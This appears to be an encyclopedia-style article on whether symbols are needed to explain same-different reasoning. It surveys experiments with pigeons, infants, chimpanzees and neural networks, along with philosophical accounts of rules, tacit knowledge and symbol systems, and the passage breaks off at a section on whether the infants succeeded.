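# Are symbols needed to explain abstract relational reasoning? Same-different tasks and the circularity objection

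## Same-different tasks and the question they raise

In a same-different task, the correct answer depends only on whether items are the same or different, not on what the items are. A pigeon does such a task when it earns food by pecking one button for two matching pictures and another button for two different ones. A child does one when deciding which of two cards goes with a third. Psychologists have given these tasks to adults, infants, apes, monkeys, crows, parrots, pigeons and honeybees, and computer scientists have given them to artificial neural networks. Both groups want to know what it takes to respond to a relation between things when the things keep changing.

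The relation here is "same", which some authors call equality and others identity. It is a function of two items: it takes x and y and gives back "true" if they are identical in the relevant respect and "false" if they are not. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, write it with numbers, roughly as follows:

same(x, y) = 1 if x = y, and 0 if x ≠ y

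A red square and a red circle are the same in colour but different in shape, so the experimenter has to decide which respect is relevant. Work on neural networks mostly avoids this difficulty by using exact identity. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) give every item one fixed code, and an item counts as the same only as itself. Everyday sameness is looser, as when two photographs show the same apple, and Geiger and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to it.

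The letters x and y in the definition are variables that any item can fill, which is why researchers use "same" as a test case for abstraction. An animal can learn to sort birds from flowers by how much each new picture resembles the old ones, because whether a picture shows a bird depends on features of the picture. But no feature of an apple makes a pair of apples a "same" pair, and the relation holds just as well between two bells or two nonsense syllables. In *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, Katz, Wright and Bodily likewise distinguish category learning, which can rest on resemblance, from abstract-concept learning, which means learning a rule that applies to things the learner has never encountered.

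### The tasks

In the simplest same-different task, the subject judges whether the two items in a single pair are the same. Katz and colleagues showed monkeys and pigeons a screen with two pictures, one above the other, and a white rectangle. If the pictures were the same, touching or pecking the lower one earned a reward. If they differed, the animal had to choose the rectangle.

In matching to sample, the solver sees a sample, A, and must then choose A over B. In non-matching to sample, the right choice is B. Hochmann, Mody and Carey (2016), in *Infants’ Representations of Same and Different in Match- and Non-Match-to-Sample*, adapted both versions for 14-month-olds, who cannot follow instructions. Three cards appear on a screen, and then one of the two side cards spins to the sound of cheering. For some infants, the spinning card always matches the middle card; for others, it never does.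 An infant who has learned the rule looks at the correct card before it spins, so an eye-tracker records where each infant looks in the second before the spin. According to *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024), matching needs only a general sense of similarity, whereas judging whether a pair is the same or different requires classifying the relation itself.

Other experiments replace the pair with a larger array. Young and Wasserman, in *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination*, showed four pigeons 16 icons scattered over a five-by-five grid. The icons were either all alike or all different, and the birds pecked a green or a red button to report which. After 4,800 trials they were right 93% of the time on the displays they had trained with and 79% of the time on displays made of new icons. However, a bird could do well on arrays by responding to how varied the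 display looks, without ever comparing one icon with another. Measured as entropy, this variety is 0 bits for sixteen identical icons and 4 bits for sixteen different ones. Pairs offer much less of this cue, because two different icons have an entropy of only 1 bit. Katz and colleagues conclude that only the two-item version tests the concept properly.

In a sequence, the items to be compared come one after another. Marcus et al. (1999) played seven-month-old infants about two minutes of synthetic speech in which every three-word "sentence" had the same form. Some infants heard ABA sentences such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li"; others heard ABB sentences such as "ga ti ti". The infants then heard test sentences made of new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and looked longer towards the source of a sentence when its form was unfamiliar. They were never rewarded or corrected, and before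 the test they heard only sentences that fitted their pattern.

Hierarchical equality is the task of judging whether two pairs show the same relation. The psychologist David Premack, who worked with chimpanzees, made it famous in 1983 as relational match-to-sample, where AA matches BB rather than CD, and EF matches CD rather than BB. The task can also be posed as a yes-or-no question about two pairs. The items in each pair can be the same or different, so this version has four types of input.

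| First pair | Second pair | Type | Do the pairs show the same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | BB | same/same | yes |
| AB | CD | different/different | yes |
| AA | BC | same/different | no |
| AB | CC | different/same | no |

In the notation above, the answer is same(same(a, b), same(c, d)). The two inner judgments concern items, and the outer one compares their results, so the task is second-order, involving a relation between relations. Matching objects cannot help, because AA and BB have no object in common. *Sameness Versus Difference From Physical Similarity to Analogy*, an essay that relies heavily on Premack's chimpanzee studies, explains that a solver can establish that A and A are alike by mentally laying one over the other, but laying AA over BB shows only a mismatch. The essay also argues, more strictly than most researchers accept, that an animal that sorts new pairs into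 alike and unlike has shown only that it detects physical similarity, and that the only proper test of sameness is one that compares pairs with pairs.

### Why the test needs new items

A solver can get a perfect score on any of these tasks without responding to sameness if the experimenter repeats a small set of items. In matching to sample with two stimuli, A and B, and the sample in the middle, the only possible displays are AAB, BBA, ABB and BAA. As *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* explains, an animal can learn to peck left for two of these and right for the other two. It could also learn one rule per sample, such as "if the sample is a heart, choose the heart". Hochmann and colleagues point out that infants in an earlier study with two pairs of symbols could have learned just four such rules. Their own study used nine pairs, which would take eighteen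 rules, and a further experiment tested infants on pictures they had not seen during familiarization.

Pigeons do sometimes memorize displays in this way. Katz and colleagues describe an experiment that Wright published in 1997, in which pigeons learned matching to sample with cartoons of an apple, a duck and some grapes. Each bird trained on six of the twelve possible displays, and Wright then tested it on the other six, where a rule such as "if duck, choose duck" would still have worked. Birds that had pecked the sample at most once before choosing did not transfer their performance to the untrained displays, so they had learned whole displays by heart. Birds that had to peck the sample twenty times before choosing were as accurate with new cartoons as with the ones they had trained on. Both groups had mastered their training displays, so the difference could not be seen in their training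 scores.

Researchers therefore look for generalization to new items, meaning correct performance on items that were not used in training. Katz and colleagues set three strict conditions for it. The test items must be unlike the training items, or resemblance could explain the result. Each should appear only once, since an animal can quickly learn about a repeated item. And accuracy on new items should equal accuracy on old ones. If an animal is right 90% of the time on training items and 70% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%, it may be using the concept on some trials and resemblance on others, or it may be using resemblance throughout, and researchers cannot tell which from the score.

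Neural networks memorize too, so researchers also test them on new items. Geiger and colleagues train networks on pairs from one set of items and test them on pairs from another, with no items in common. Tong and Pehlevan train on a fixed, finite set of items and generate new ones for every test question.

A perfect score on new items shows that the solver is not relying on a list of learned associations, but, as Hochmann and colleagues say of the animal studies, it does not show which abstract representation the solver is using. In their own study, infants who learned the non-matching rule seemed to avoid the matching card rather than look for the different one, a strategy that requires the concept "same" but not "different".

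### What a neural network is

A neural network is a model that turns lists of numbers into outputs through weighted connections that training adjusts. In the simplest network that Geiger and colleagues used, each item is a list of ten numbers, and a pair of items is the two lists joined end to end. These numbers go to a layer of units between input and output, called the hidden layer. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The output layer then applies its own weights to the hidden units' values and classifies the pair as "same" or "different".

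A small example shows how arithmetic of this kind can compute equality. Let the two items be single numbers, a and b. One hidden unit computes a − b and the other computes b − a, each replacing a negative result with zero, and the output unit adds the two results. For 3 and 3, the output is 0. For 3 and 5, the hidden units give 0 and 2, so the output is 2. The output is always zero when the numbers are the same and above zero when they are different. Geiger and colleagues give weights that do this for items of two numbers each.

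In an actual experiment, though, the weights start at random values and are adjusted by training rather than set by hand. For each example, the network produces an answer, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error, so that every weight can move a little in the direction that reduces the error. This repeats over thousands of examples. Researchers can show by algebra that suitable weights exist, but they need experiments or a mathematical theory of the training process to find out whether training reaches them and how many examples it takes.

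### The puzzle and three replies to it

The results across species and ages look odd together. Honeybees learn sameness and apply it to new stimuli, according to Giurfa (2021) in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, and newborns respond to identity relations. Yet three- and four-year-old children failed the two-item relational task in Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues' *Children's representation of abstract relations in relational/array match-to-sample tasks*, and most apes fail it without language training or other special preparation. Four-year-olds did pass without training in Shivaram, Shao and colleagues' *The Role of Language in Forming the Concepts Same and Different* (2026). Carstensen and Frank (2021), in *Do graded representations support abstract thought?*, sum up decades of such work as "surprising successes and puzzling failures". The bees' task is much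 simpler than the one most apes fail, so these results don't show that bees outperform apes. But the harder task uses the same relation, applied again to its own results, and it isn't obvious why chimpanzees or preschoolers should fail at that extra step.

One view is that success on these tasks is evidence of symbols. In this debate, a symbol is roughly an internal state that stands for a thing or a relation, combines with other such states by rules, and applies whatever the items are. Marcus et al. propose that infants extract rules over variables. For the ABA sentences, the rule would be that the third word repeats the first, whatever the first is. They argue that simpler mechanisms cannot explain the infants' behavior.

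Geiger and colleagues object that this reasoning can become circular. If passing a same-different task implies a symbol for "same", then newborns and bees have that symbol, since they pass such tasks. But if we infer symbols from every success, they cannot explain why one task is easy and another hard.

Another reply is to look for the explanation in learning, specifically in what the solver has experienced, how that changes its internal states, and how much training a task takes as a result. Carstensen and Frank suggest that same-different reasoning relies on graded representations, which would allow competence to come in degrees. Tong and Pehlevan give a mathematical version for neural networks, in which the number of different items a network must be trained on before it generalizes depends on how much its internal representations change during training.

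The last two replies often come from the same people, but they are separate claims. The charge of circularity could be right even if no learning theory yet predicts which tasks are hard. People who believe in symbols also don't have to use them to explain every success. For example, Kroupin and Carey (2022) argue in *The Importance of Inference in Relational Reasoning* that a solver can pass simple matching without a symbol for "same", by storing the sample and looking for it again, but that the relational task does require such a symbol.

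## What it means to have a symbolic representation

Kroupin and Carey's view depends on a fairly definite idea of a symbol for "same", but other writers use the word "symbol" more loosely. Geiger and colleagues describe the view they oppose as holding that success implies a "symbolic description in the mind of the solver". Someone who says this about a bee or a child could be making any of four claims.

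Saying that a solver represents sameness symbolically can mean four different things. The description claim is that a theorist can describe the task with a rule, here the predicate same(x, y). The fit claim is that the solver's answers agree with the rule. The causal claim is that some state inside the solver plays the part of the rule's variables or its result, so that changing the state changes the answer as the rule predicts. The symbol-system claim, the most demanding, is that the solver holds discrete symbols, binds them to variables, and has rules for combining them.

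The description claim is true of every same-different task by definition, and it implies nothing about the solver. Geiger and colleagues mention an argument that draws a stronger conclusion from it, that their own networks may be symbolic under some definition because a symbolic rule generates their training labels. By that argument, crows, baboons and children may be symbolic too, since experimenters reward them according to the same rule. In each case the designer of the training used the rule, and the solver may or may not contain anything like it.

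### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Philosophers have long discussed the gap between the fit claim and anything stronger. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two schools in Denmark that teach boys English, one from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin and the other from a streamlined modern grammar. Suppose the two grammars allow exactly the same sentences. The boys all end up sounding alike, so both grammars fit what every boy says, but each grammar guides only the boys who learned it.

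For Quine, behavior fits a rule when the rule truly describes it, as the law of falling bodies describes a falling stone. A rule guides behavior only when it is a cause of that behavior, and for people this requires that they know the rule and can state it. By that standard, the rule "same" does not guide honeybees or seven-month-old infants, since neither can state it. The dispute over animals and infants is therefore about a middle ground, where a rule guides behavior although the behaver cannot state it. Quine found this middle ground in the work of the linguist Noam Chomsky, whose followers held that native speakers implicitly use one particular grammar even when another would allow the same sentences.

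Quine objected that if two sets of rules agree on every sentence, no judgment about whether a sentence is acceptable can show which set a speaker is using. Asking the speaker doesn't help either, because the investigator doesn't yet know what the question means. Quine did not rule out that a speaker could be using one set rather than the other, but he wanted a criterion for telling which. He suggested that it would have to involve other dispositions, such as a readiness to accept some inferences or transformations of sentences and not others.

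The same difficulty arises for equality. The rules "answer 'same' when x is identical to y" and "answer 'same' when the differences between x and y add up to zero" give the same answer for every possible pair of numerical items, so even a perfect score on new items cannot show which rule was used.

A rule can describe a system's behavior well without being represented inside the system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett tells of a designer of chess programs who criticized a rival's program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program, at any of its many levels of explicit representation, meant "I should get my queen out early."

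Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes how a chess program could regularly bring its queen out too early without representing a rule that tells it to. Perhaps the program considers its lowest-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well. If its scoring favors aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, it will reach the queen too soon. Or perhaps it has poor tactics for controlling the center, and good opponents exploit them to draw the queen out. In that case the regularity depends on the opponents as much as on the program. Similarly, a pigeon that responds only to how varied a 16-icon display looks will fit the rule "same" as long as the experimenter shows only uniform and fully mixed displays.

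Cummins also distinguishes representing a rule from executing it. A program may contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" and carry it out without having any representation of that instruction to reason about or revise. The program is then disposed to move the queen early, much as a rubber band is disposed to stretch when pulled. So even finding the rule in a solver's program would not show that the solver represents the rule.

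### Tacit knowledge

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies tried to supply the criterion Quine had asked for. Evans imagined a language of a hundred sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. One theory of the language lists the meanings of all hundred sentences. Another gives a meaning to each name and each predicate, twenty in all. Both theories yield the same hundred sentence meanings, so both fit a competent speaker. But they predict different patterns of learning and forgetting. If a speaker who forgets one name loses all ten sentences containing it at once, the second theory matches a structure in the speaker that the list does not.

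Davies developed this into an account with three grades, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to present-day AI systems. The lowest grade is conformity, which is Quine's fitting. The highest is explicit knowledge, where a system stores a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" and retrieves it to answer a question. Tacit knowledge is in between. The rule describes a structure inside the system that causes its behavior, but the system does not store the rule as a statement.

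Budding illustrates the difference between conformity and tacit knowledge with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers may fit both the rule "pointy ears mean cat" and the rule "slitted pupils mean cat". A picture of a dog with slitted pupils could separate the two, but the surviving rule would still describe only the network's behavior. To credit the network with tacit knowledge of the rule, a researcher has to find the structure responsible and be able to predict the effect of altering it. Budding cites an experiment in which researchers edited a language model's association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to place the tower in Berlin. The edited model then described passing the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower, so the edit had changed a state that several answers depended on.

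Davies also required causal systematicity, roughly that all the cases a rule covers share a common inner cause. He thought neural networks could not meet his requirements. Budding argues that large language models can, and calls the evidence that some do convincing but preliminary. Philosophers also dispute whether "knowledge" is the right word for a state whose owner may lack the concepts needed to express the rule. That dispute matters little here, because testing the causal claim about same-different solvers only requires finding the state, changing it, and seeing whether the answers change as the rule predicts.

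### Symbols in the strict sense

A system of symbols requires more than tacit knowledge of a rule. In the best-known statement of what else is needed, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn set out two conditions for what they call a Classical model of the mind. The first is that its representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics. Some representations are simple and others are built from parts that are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they fit together. The second condition is that mental processes respond to this structure. For example, an operation might apply to any representation of the form "P and Q" and produce P, however complicated P and Q are.

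They compare two small machines that both get from "A and B" to "A". The Classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it, the machine writes P. The expression "A and B" literally contains "A". The other machine is a network in which exciting one node excites another. A researcher may label the nodes "A and B" and "A", but the first node does not contain the second, and the network would run the same way with any other labels. So calling part of a network "the same detector" does not give that part any structure.

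Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions do not require explicit rules, because a Classical machine can have its rules built in and represent only the things the rules apply to. The conditions also allow that a network of simple units could implement a Classical system, as a brain made of neurons might. But Fodor and Pylyshyn deny that a network with only causal links between its representations is already a Classical system.

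*The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023) lists six properties of a "language of thought", the term the philosopher Jerry Fodor made standard for an inner system of symbols.

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Separate parts stand for separate things, so "square" can drop out of "pink square object" and leave the rest intact |
| Role-filler independence | "John" is the same symbol in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and the role of the one who loves is the same whoever fills it |
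| Predicate–argument structure | A predicate applies to an argument to form something true or false, as in "Mary is tall" |
| Logical operators | There are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if" |
| Inferential promiscuity | Representations are available for inference automatically and without the help of natural language |
| Abstract content | A symbol can stand for bottles in general, with no particular shape or color |

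Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expect these properties to occur together, so that finding some makes the others more likely, but they don't require a symbol system to have them all. They allow that different species, or different systems in one mind, may have only some. This makes the symbol-system claim a matter of degree, which suits evidence from animals but makes the claim harder to refute, since a missing property never counts decisively against it.

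Researchers also disagree about which half of the strict sense matters. Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, separates the idea that thoughts have structure from the idea that thinking consists of computation on symbols. He accepts the first and opposes the second, and he thinks Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend only the first. A solver could therefore have a structured representation of two items being the same, even if the process that produced it was nothing like a program.

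### Levels of analysis

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level specifies what function the system computes. The algorithmic level specifies the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. The function same(x, y) belongs to the computational level, and many algorithms compute it.

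Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, use Marr's levels of analysis to try to reconcile symbolic and neural network accounts. They propose that symbolic systems characterize the abstract problems that both people and machines have to solve, and that neural networks describe the processes that solve them.

The distinction between levels also shows why a neural network is not symbolic just because it runs on an ordinary computer, as most do, with hardware and software full of variables and symbols. Shea (2023), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, argues that those variables belong to the implementation. Claims about what kind of computation a network performs concern the patterns of activity in its layers, whatever hardware runs it. Conversely, many computer chips compare two numbers by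 subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result is zero, but a program that uses this comparison can still be symbolic.

### Three solvers

Solvers simple enough to inspect completely are useful test cases for the four claims. The description claim holds for all these solvers because they face the same task.

The simplest way to do a same-different task is with a lookup table. For ten items, the table has a hundred rows, one for each ordered pair, giving the answer "same" for (A, A), "different" for (A, B), and so on. It is correct on all hundred pairs but has no row for any pair that includes an eleventh item. A designer could add a default answer of "different", but then the table would be wrong about every new item paired with itself, and would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of new "same" and "different" pairs.

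The causal claim is false of the table, in the way Evans's example illustrates. Changing the answer stored for (A, A) does not change the answer for (B, B). The stored answers do cause the outputs, but no single state causes all the "same" answers. Shea calls this kind of processing content-specific, meaning that we can infer little about what the system should do with one input from what it does with another.

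The next solver is a program that stores the first item under the name x and the second under y, computes EQ(x, y), and prints "same" if the result is TRUE and "different" if it is FALSE. It answers correctly for any items it can read, including ones its programmer never considered. It also fully satisfies the causal claim, because copying the contents of x into y makes the answer "same", and flipping the result from TRUE to FALSE changes the answer whatever the items are.

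Whether the program meets the symbol-system claim depends on the code around that one line. The line binds items to variables, and either variable can take any item. But a program that makes a single comparison and stops never builds a representation out of other representations. The program clearly meets the claim when the result of one call can fill a variable in another, as in EQ(EQ(A, B), EQ(C, D)), which solves the hierarchical task. It then has structured expressions and processes them according to their form, as Fodor and Pylyshyn require. It still lacks some of the six language-of-thought properties. For instance, if it only prints its result, no other process can use that result in reasoning.

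The last solver is a small neural network, the earlier one-number example extended to items of two numbers, with weights that Geiger and colleagues set by hand. Now a = (a₁, a₂) and b = (b₁, b₂), and there are four hidden units instead of two:

h₁ = max(0, a₁ − b₁)
h₂ = max(0, a₂ − b₂)
h₃ = max(0, b₁ − a₁)
h₄ = max(0, b₂ − a₂)

The sum of the four, s, equals |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|, the total difference between the items. The network has two scores, s for "different" and 0 for "same". The softmax function turns these into two positive numbers that add up to 1, eˢ/(eˢ + 1) for "different" and 1/(eˢ + 1) for "same".

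If a = (2, 1) and b = (2, 1), every difference is 0, so s = 0 and the output is (0.5, 0.5). If b is instead (1, 3), the differences a₁ − b₁ and b₂ − a₂ are 1 and 2, and the other two units give zero because their differences are negative. So s = 3, and since e³ is about 20.1, the output is about (0.95, 0.05). Identical items always give a tie, and items that differ always give a larger first number. Someone reading the output can therefore answer "same" on a tie and "different" otherwise, and be right about every pair.

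The perfect record depends on counting a tie as "same". The items (2, 1) and (2, 1.01) give roughly (0.502, 0.498), nearly a tie. If the network must instead give "same" the higher score, we can let "same" win whenever s is below some threshold, say 0.1. For any finite set of items, some threshold is small enough to classify all of them correctly, but for any threshold, some different items are close enough to be classified as "same". Geiger and colleagues prove that no choice of weights avoids this. The scores change continuously with the inputs, so if "same" wins outright for a pair (x, x), it also wins for x paired with something very slightly different. The EQ program does not make this error.

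The network meets the causal claim for the result of the rule. Setting the four hidden units to zero while the network processes the items (2, 1) and (1, 3) changes the output to (0.5, 0.5), the answer for identical items. Setting s to 3 for two identical items changes the answer to "different". A single quantity determines every answer, and the network treats all items alike, so unlike the lookup table, it is not content-specific. It also has something like variables, because the first two inputs always hold one item and the last two hold the other.

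The network lacks a symbol system. Its input contains the two items side by side, but its hidden layer does not. The pair (5, 5) and (4, 7) produces the same hidden values, 1, 0, 0 and 2, as the pair (2, 1) and (1, 3), so nothing after that layer can recover which items were involved. The output is also a poor symbol for "different", because its value depends on how different the items are. An output is a list of two numbers, like an item, so one can feed two outputs back into the network to ask whether two pairs show the same relation. With two "same" pairs, both outputs are (0.5, 0.5) and the network correctly gives a tie. With one pair of each kind, it correctly gives no tie. But (2, 1) with (1, 3) gives (0.95, 0.05), while (2, 1) with (2, 2) gives (0.73, 0.27). Both pairs are "different", yet the outputs differ by a total of about 0.44, so the network wrongly gives no tie.

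The EQ program never makes this mistake because it returns the same FALSE for every pair that differs. Adding a step that turns every output other than a tie into one fixed code would repair the network and give it a reusable discrete state for "different." So this network is quite close to a simple symbol system, at least for this task.

| Claim | Lookup table | Program calling EQ(x, y) | Small network |
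|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fit | Only on listed pairs | On every pair it can read | On every pair, if a tie counts as "same" |
| Causal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Symbol system | No | Yes, if results can fill x and y | No |

### What "needed to explain" can mean

Whether same-different reasoning needs symbols depends on which of these claims is at stake and on what "needed" means. If it means that the behavior could not occur without symbols, one solver that succeeds without them is enough to refute the claim. The small network does this for the symbol-system claim, but only for judging single pairs of numerical items. Whether networks can learn such a solution from examples is a separate question. The hierarchical task is a harder test, which the network failed because it lacked a discrete output. If "symbol" means no more than the causal claim requires, it is much safer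 to say that symbols are needed, but not very informative, because any solver that judges new items correctly must have some state that separates "same" pairs from "different" ones whatever the items are, even if it is only the last state before the answer.

A more modest reading is that symbols are part of the best explanation of human minds, and perhaps of some animal minds. A network that manages without symbols does not refute this, because the question is how actual minds work. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that the language of thought best explains a wide range of evidence, from vision to infant reasoning, though they deny that it is the only possible account of thinking. A reply to this argument also has to compare explanations. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators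 all predict human behavior poorly, and that the hypothesis describes what thinking ought to be like. Griffiths and colleagues point out that researchers used to treat the ability to combine ideas and produce new ones as a sign of symbols, but neural networks now do these things as well. For instance, about 67% of the sentences that the language model GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. These abilities therefore no longer favor the symbolic explanation over its rival.

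Finally, "needed" may mean only that symbols are useful for describing what a solver does. Griffiths and colleagues accept this reading, which places symbols at Marr's computational level. Researchers can hardly set a same-different task or score the answers without some notion of same(x, y), which also lets them compare a bee's task with a chimpanzee's. But this description fits the lookup table, the program and the network equally, so its usefulness gives no reason to prefer one mechanism over another. Griffiths and colleagues think the differences show up where behavior departs from the symbolic ideal. For example, both people and language models let their knowledge of the world interfere when they judge whether an argument is logically valid. Griffiths and colleagues expect neural networks to account for such lapses more precisely than purely symbolic models do.

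## The argument from success to symbols

A symbolic description can be useful whatever goes on inside the solver. Some researchers go further and infer, from a solver's success with new items, that the solver itself has symbols. The inference has three premises:

- The success premise: the solver responds correctly to sameness or difference among items it has never met.
- The variable premise: to do this, the solver must compute a function over variables, such as same(x, y), because nothing it knows about familiar items covers the new ones.
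- The symbol premise: only a system with symbols for variables and for the relations between them can compute such a function.

If all three premises are true, the solver has those symbols. Anyone who denies that infants or honeybees have them has to reject at least one premise, and critics have attacked each of the three.

Geiger and colleagues attribute the inference to Marcus et al. and to Premack, but neither held it in such a general form. Marcus et al. offered evidence that infants succeed and that mechanisms without variables cannot explain their success. Gary Marcus, the lead author, defended the symbol premise elsewhere, but made an exception for certain unusual neural networks. Premack applied the variable premise only to hierarchical equality, and thought an animal could match an apple to an apple by comparing something like mental pictures.

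### The experiments with seven-month-olds

Marcus et al. wanted to know what infants bring to language learning. Earlier work had shown that eight-month-olds pick up statistics such as transitional probabilities, meaning how likely one item is to follow another. In the sentences "The boy loves apples" and "The boy loves oranges", "boy" always follows "the", a transitional probability of 1, while "apples" follows "loves" half the time. Marcus et al. asked whether infants can also learn "algebraic" rules, which hold for any item, just as any number can replace x in y = x + 2.

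Marcus et al. ran three experiments with 16 infants in each. The infant sat on a parent's lap in a booth with a light and a loudspeaker on either side. The parent listened to music on headphones to avoid influencing the infant's response. The speakers first played 16 training sentences three times each. In each of the 12 test trials, one of the side lights flashed, and once the infant turned to it, the speaker behind it repeated a sentence made of new words until the infant looked away for two seconds or 15 seconds had passed. In half of the trials, the sentence had the same form as the training sentences, and in the other half it had a different form. Marcus et al. measured how long the infant looked towards the light.

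In the first experiment, which used ABA and ABB sentences, infants looked for 6.3 seconds on average when the new sentence had the familiar form and for 9.0 seconds when it did not. But infants trained on ABA sentences could have recognized "wo fe wo" without noticing that a word was repeated. Its words begin with a voiced consonant, an unvoiced one and a voiced one (the vocal cords vibrate for "w" but not for "f"), and three of the ABA training sentences, including "ga ti ga", have the same sequence. For the second experiment, Marcus et al. chose training words that all began with voiced consonants, so the training gave infants no information about sequences of voiced and unvoiced sounds.

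ABB sentences contain the same word twice in a row and ABA sentences do not, so an infant could still tell them apart just by noticing the repetition. The third experiment therefore compared ABB with AAB, which also contains an immediate repetition.

| Experiment | Forms compared | Looking time, familiar form | Looking time, other form | Infants who looked longer for the other form | Effect size (g) |
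|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA and ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 | 1.13 |
| 2 | ABA and ABB | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 | 0.76 |
| 3 | AAB and ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 | 1.19 |

The effect sizes come from *ManyBabies 3*, a later study by Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, reduced slightly for small samples. A value of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart, which is very large for infant research.

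Marcus et al. argue from these results by elimination. The transitional probabilities in every test sentence are zero, because the infants had never heard the words, so these probabilities cannot distinguish the two forms. Memory for particular sentences cannot distinguish them either, since all the test sentences are equally new. Memory for sequences of sounds might explain the first experiment but not the other two, and counting immediate repetitions might explain the first two but not the third. Marcus et al. conclude that infants quickly extract rules relating placeholders, such as "item I is the same as item J", from very little speech. They propose that infants have at least two learning devices, one that tracks statistics and one that manipulates variables, but leave open whether the second is specific to language.

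Like any argument by elimination, this one is only as good as its list of alternatives.

### Marcus on what ordinary networks cannot learn

The infant data support at most the variable premise. To support the symbol premise, Marcus et al. turned to the neural networks that many psychologists then favored as models of language learning. They simulated a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one word at a time and keeps a trace of its previous state. The network could not distinguish the familiar form from the other when the words were new. Marcus et al. explain that training adjusts the weights for each word separately, so learning about "ga" does not change how the network processes "wo". If the input units represent phonetic features rather than whole words, the network can handle new words, but only if those words contain no new features.

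Marcus argued in papers from 1998 and in the book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that the trouble goes back to identity itself. In one simulation, a network learned to copy a row of binary digits from its input units to its output units. The training examples were all even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. People who see 1010 paired with 1010 and 0100 paired with 0100 will say that 1111 goes with 1111. The network answered 1110. The correct value for its last output unit had always been 0 in training, so the algorithm had trained that unit to stay off, and nothing the other units learned about copying could change that. Marcus also used sentences such as "a rose is a rose", which people can complete immediately for a word they have never heard, but the network could not.

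The network's answer is consistent with its training examples, which fit the rules "copy every digit" and "copy all but the last digit and then write 0" equally well. Marcus argued that people settle on the first rule, so a model of people should too. It is less clear how much the simulations prove about networks in general. Geiger and colleagues agree that such networks fail, but attribute the failure to inputs in which each item or property has its own unit.

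Marcus et al. made a narrower claim than their critics sometimes suggested. They blamed the network designs popular at the time, which had no explicit representation of variables, rather than neural networks in general. They wrote that a network by John Hummel and Keith Holyoak did represent variables and might be the basis for a model of the infants. Marcus's version of the symbol premise therefore allows neural networks to solve these tasks, provided that they represent variables and the relations between them.

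### Premack's two codes

Premack came to a similar view by comparing chimpanzees that had learned to communicate with plastic tokens to chimpanzees that had not. The tokens stood for objects, actions and relations, including "same" and "different". All the chimpanzees could match an object to an identical object, but only the token-trained ones could match AA to BB rather than to CD. Sarah, the best known of the token-trained chimpanzees, could also complete analogies and match a half-full container to half an apple.

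In *The Codes of Man and Beasts* (1983), Premack explained the pattern with two kinds of mental code. An imaginal code represents things much as they look, which is enough to recognize an object, remember where it is, or judge that two apples are alike. An abstract code represents a relation separately from the things it relates. Premack argued that hierarchical equality requires the abstract code.

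The evidence for a link to language was that token training improved performance on tasks involving relations between relations, proportions or analogies, but not on tasks about where objects were in space, which an imaginal code can handle. Premack thought that chimpanzees already have some capacity for an abstract code, and that language training teaches them to use it instead of relying on appearance, as they usually do. He did not think that training could give an abstract code to a species without one.

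Premack's argument has an advantage over the one from infant looking times because it draws on failures as well as successes. Premack attributes the failures to the lack of something that the successful animals had. The argument's weakness is that token training changes several things at once, giving the animal a system of communication, practice with abstract problems, and a particular object that always goes with "same".

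Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997) separated some of these. They tested Sarah alongside three chimpanzees that had learned about tokens and numbers but had never had language training. The experimenters rewarded every choice, so the animals could not learn the correct answer during the test. All three matched relations to relations about as well as Sarah did. Thompson and colleagues concluded that the important factor was experience with arbitrary tokens consistently paired with abstract relations, and that language as such was unnecessary.

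This weakens the link to language but fits rather well with the idea that hierarchical equality requires some kind of symbol. A token could give a chimpanzee a single fixed code for "different", which the small hand-set network lacked. If AB and CD both evoke the same token, the chimpanzee only has to match a token to itself, which is easier than matching two relations.

The evidence comes from only a few animals, though, and their training also gave them long practice at attending to whether things match. They may have used the tokens as a code during the test, or only learned from them what to look for. Baboons and crows have since passed versions of the relational task too, so learning tokens is at best one way to succeed at it.

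### Did the infants succeed?

For more than twenty years, researchers took it for granted that infants succeed at abstract relational tasks and argued over what explained their success. The evidence now goes against that assumption, at least for the task that Marcus et al. used.

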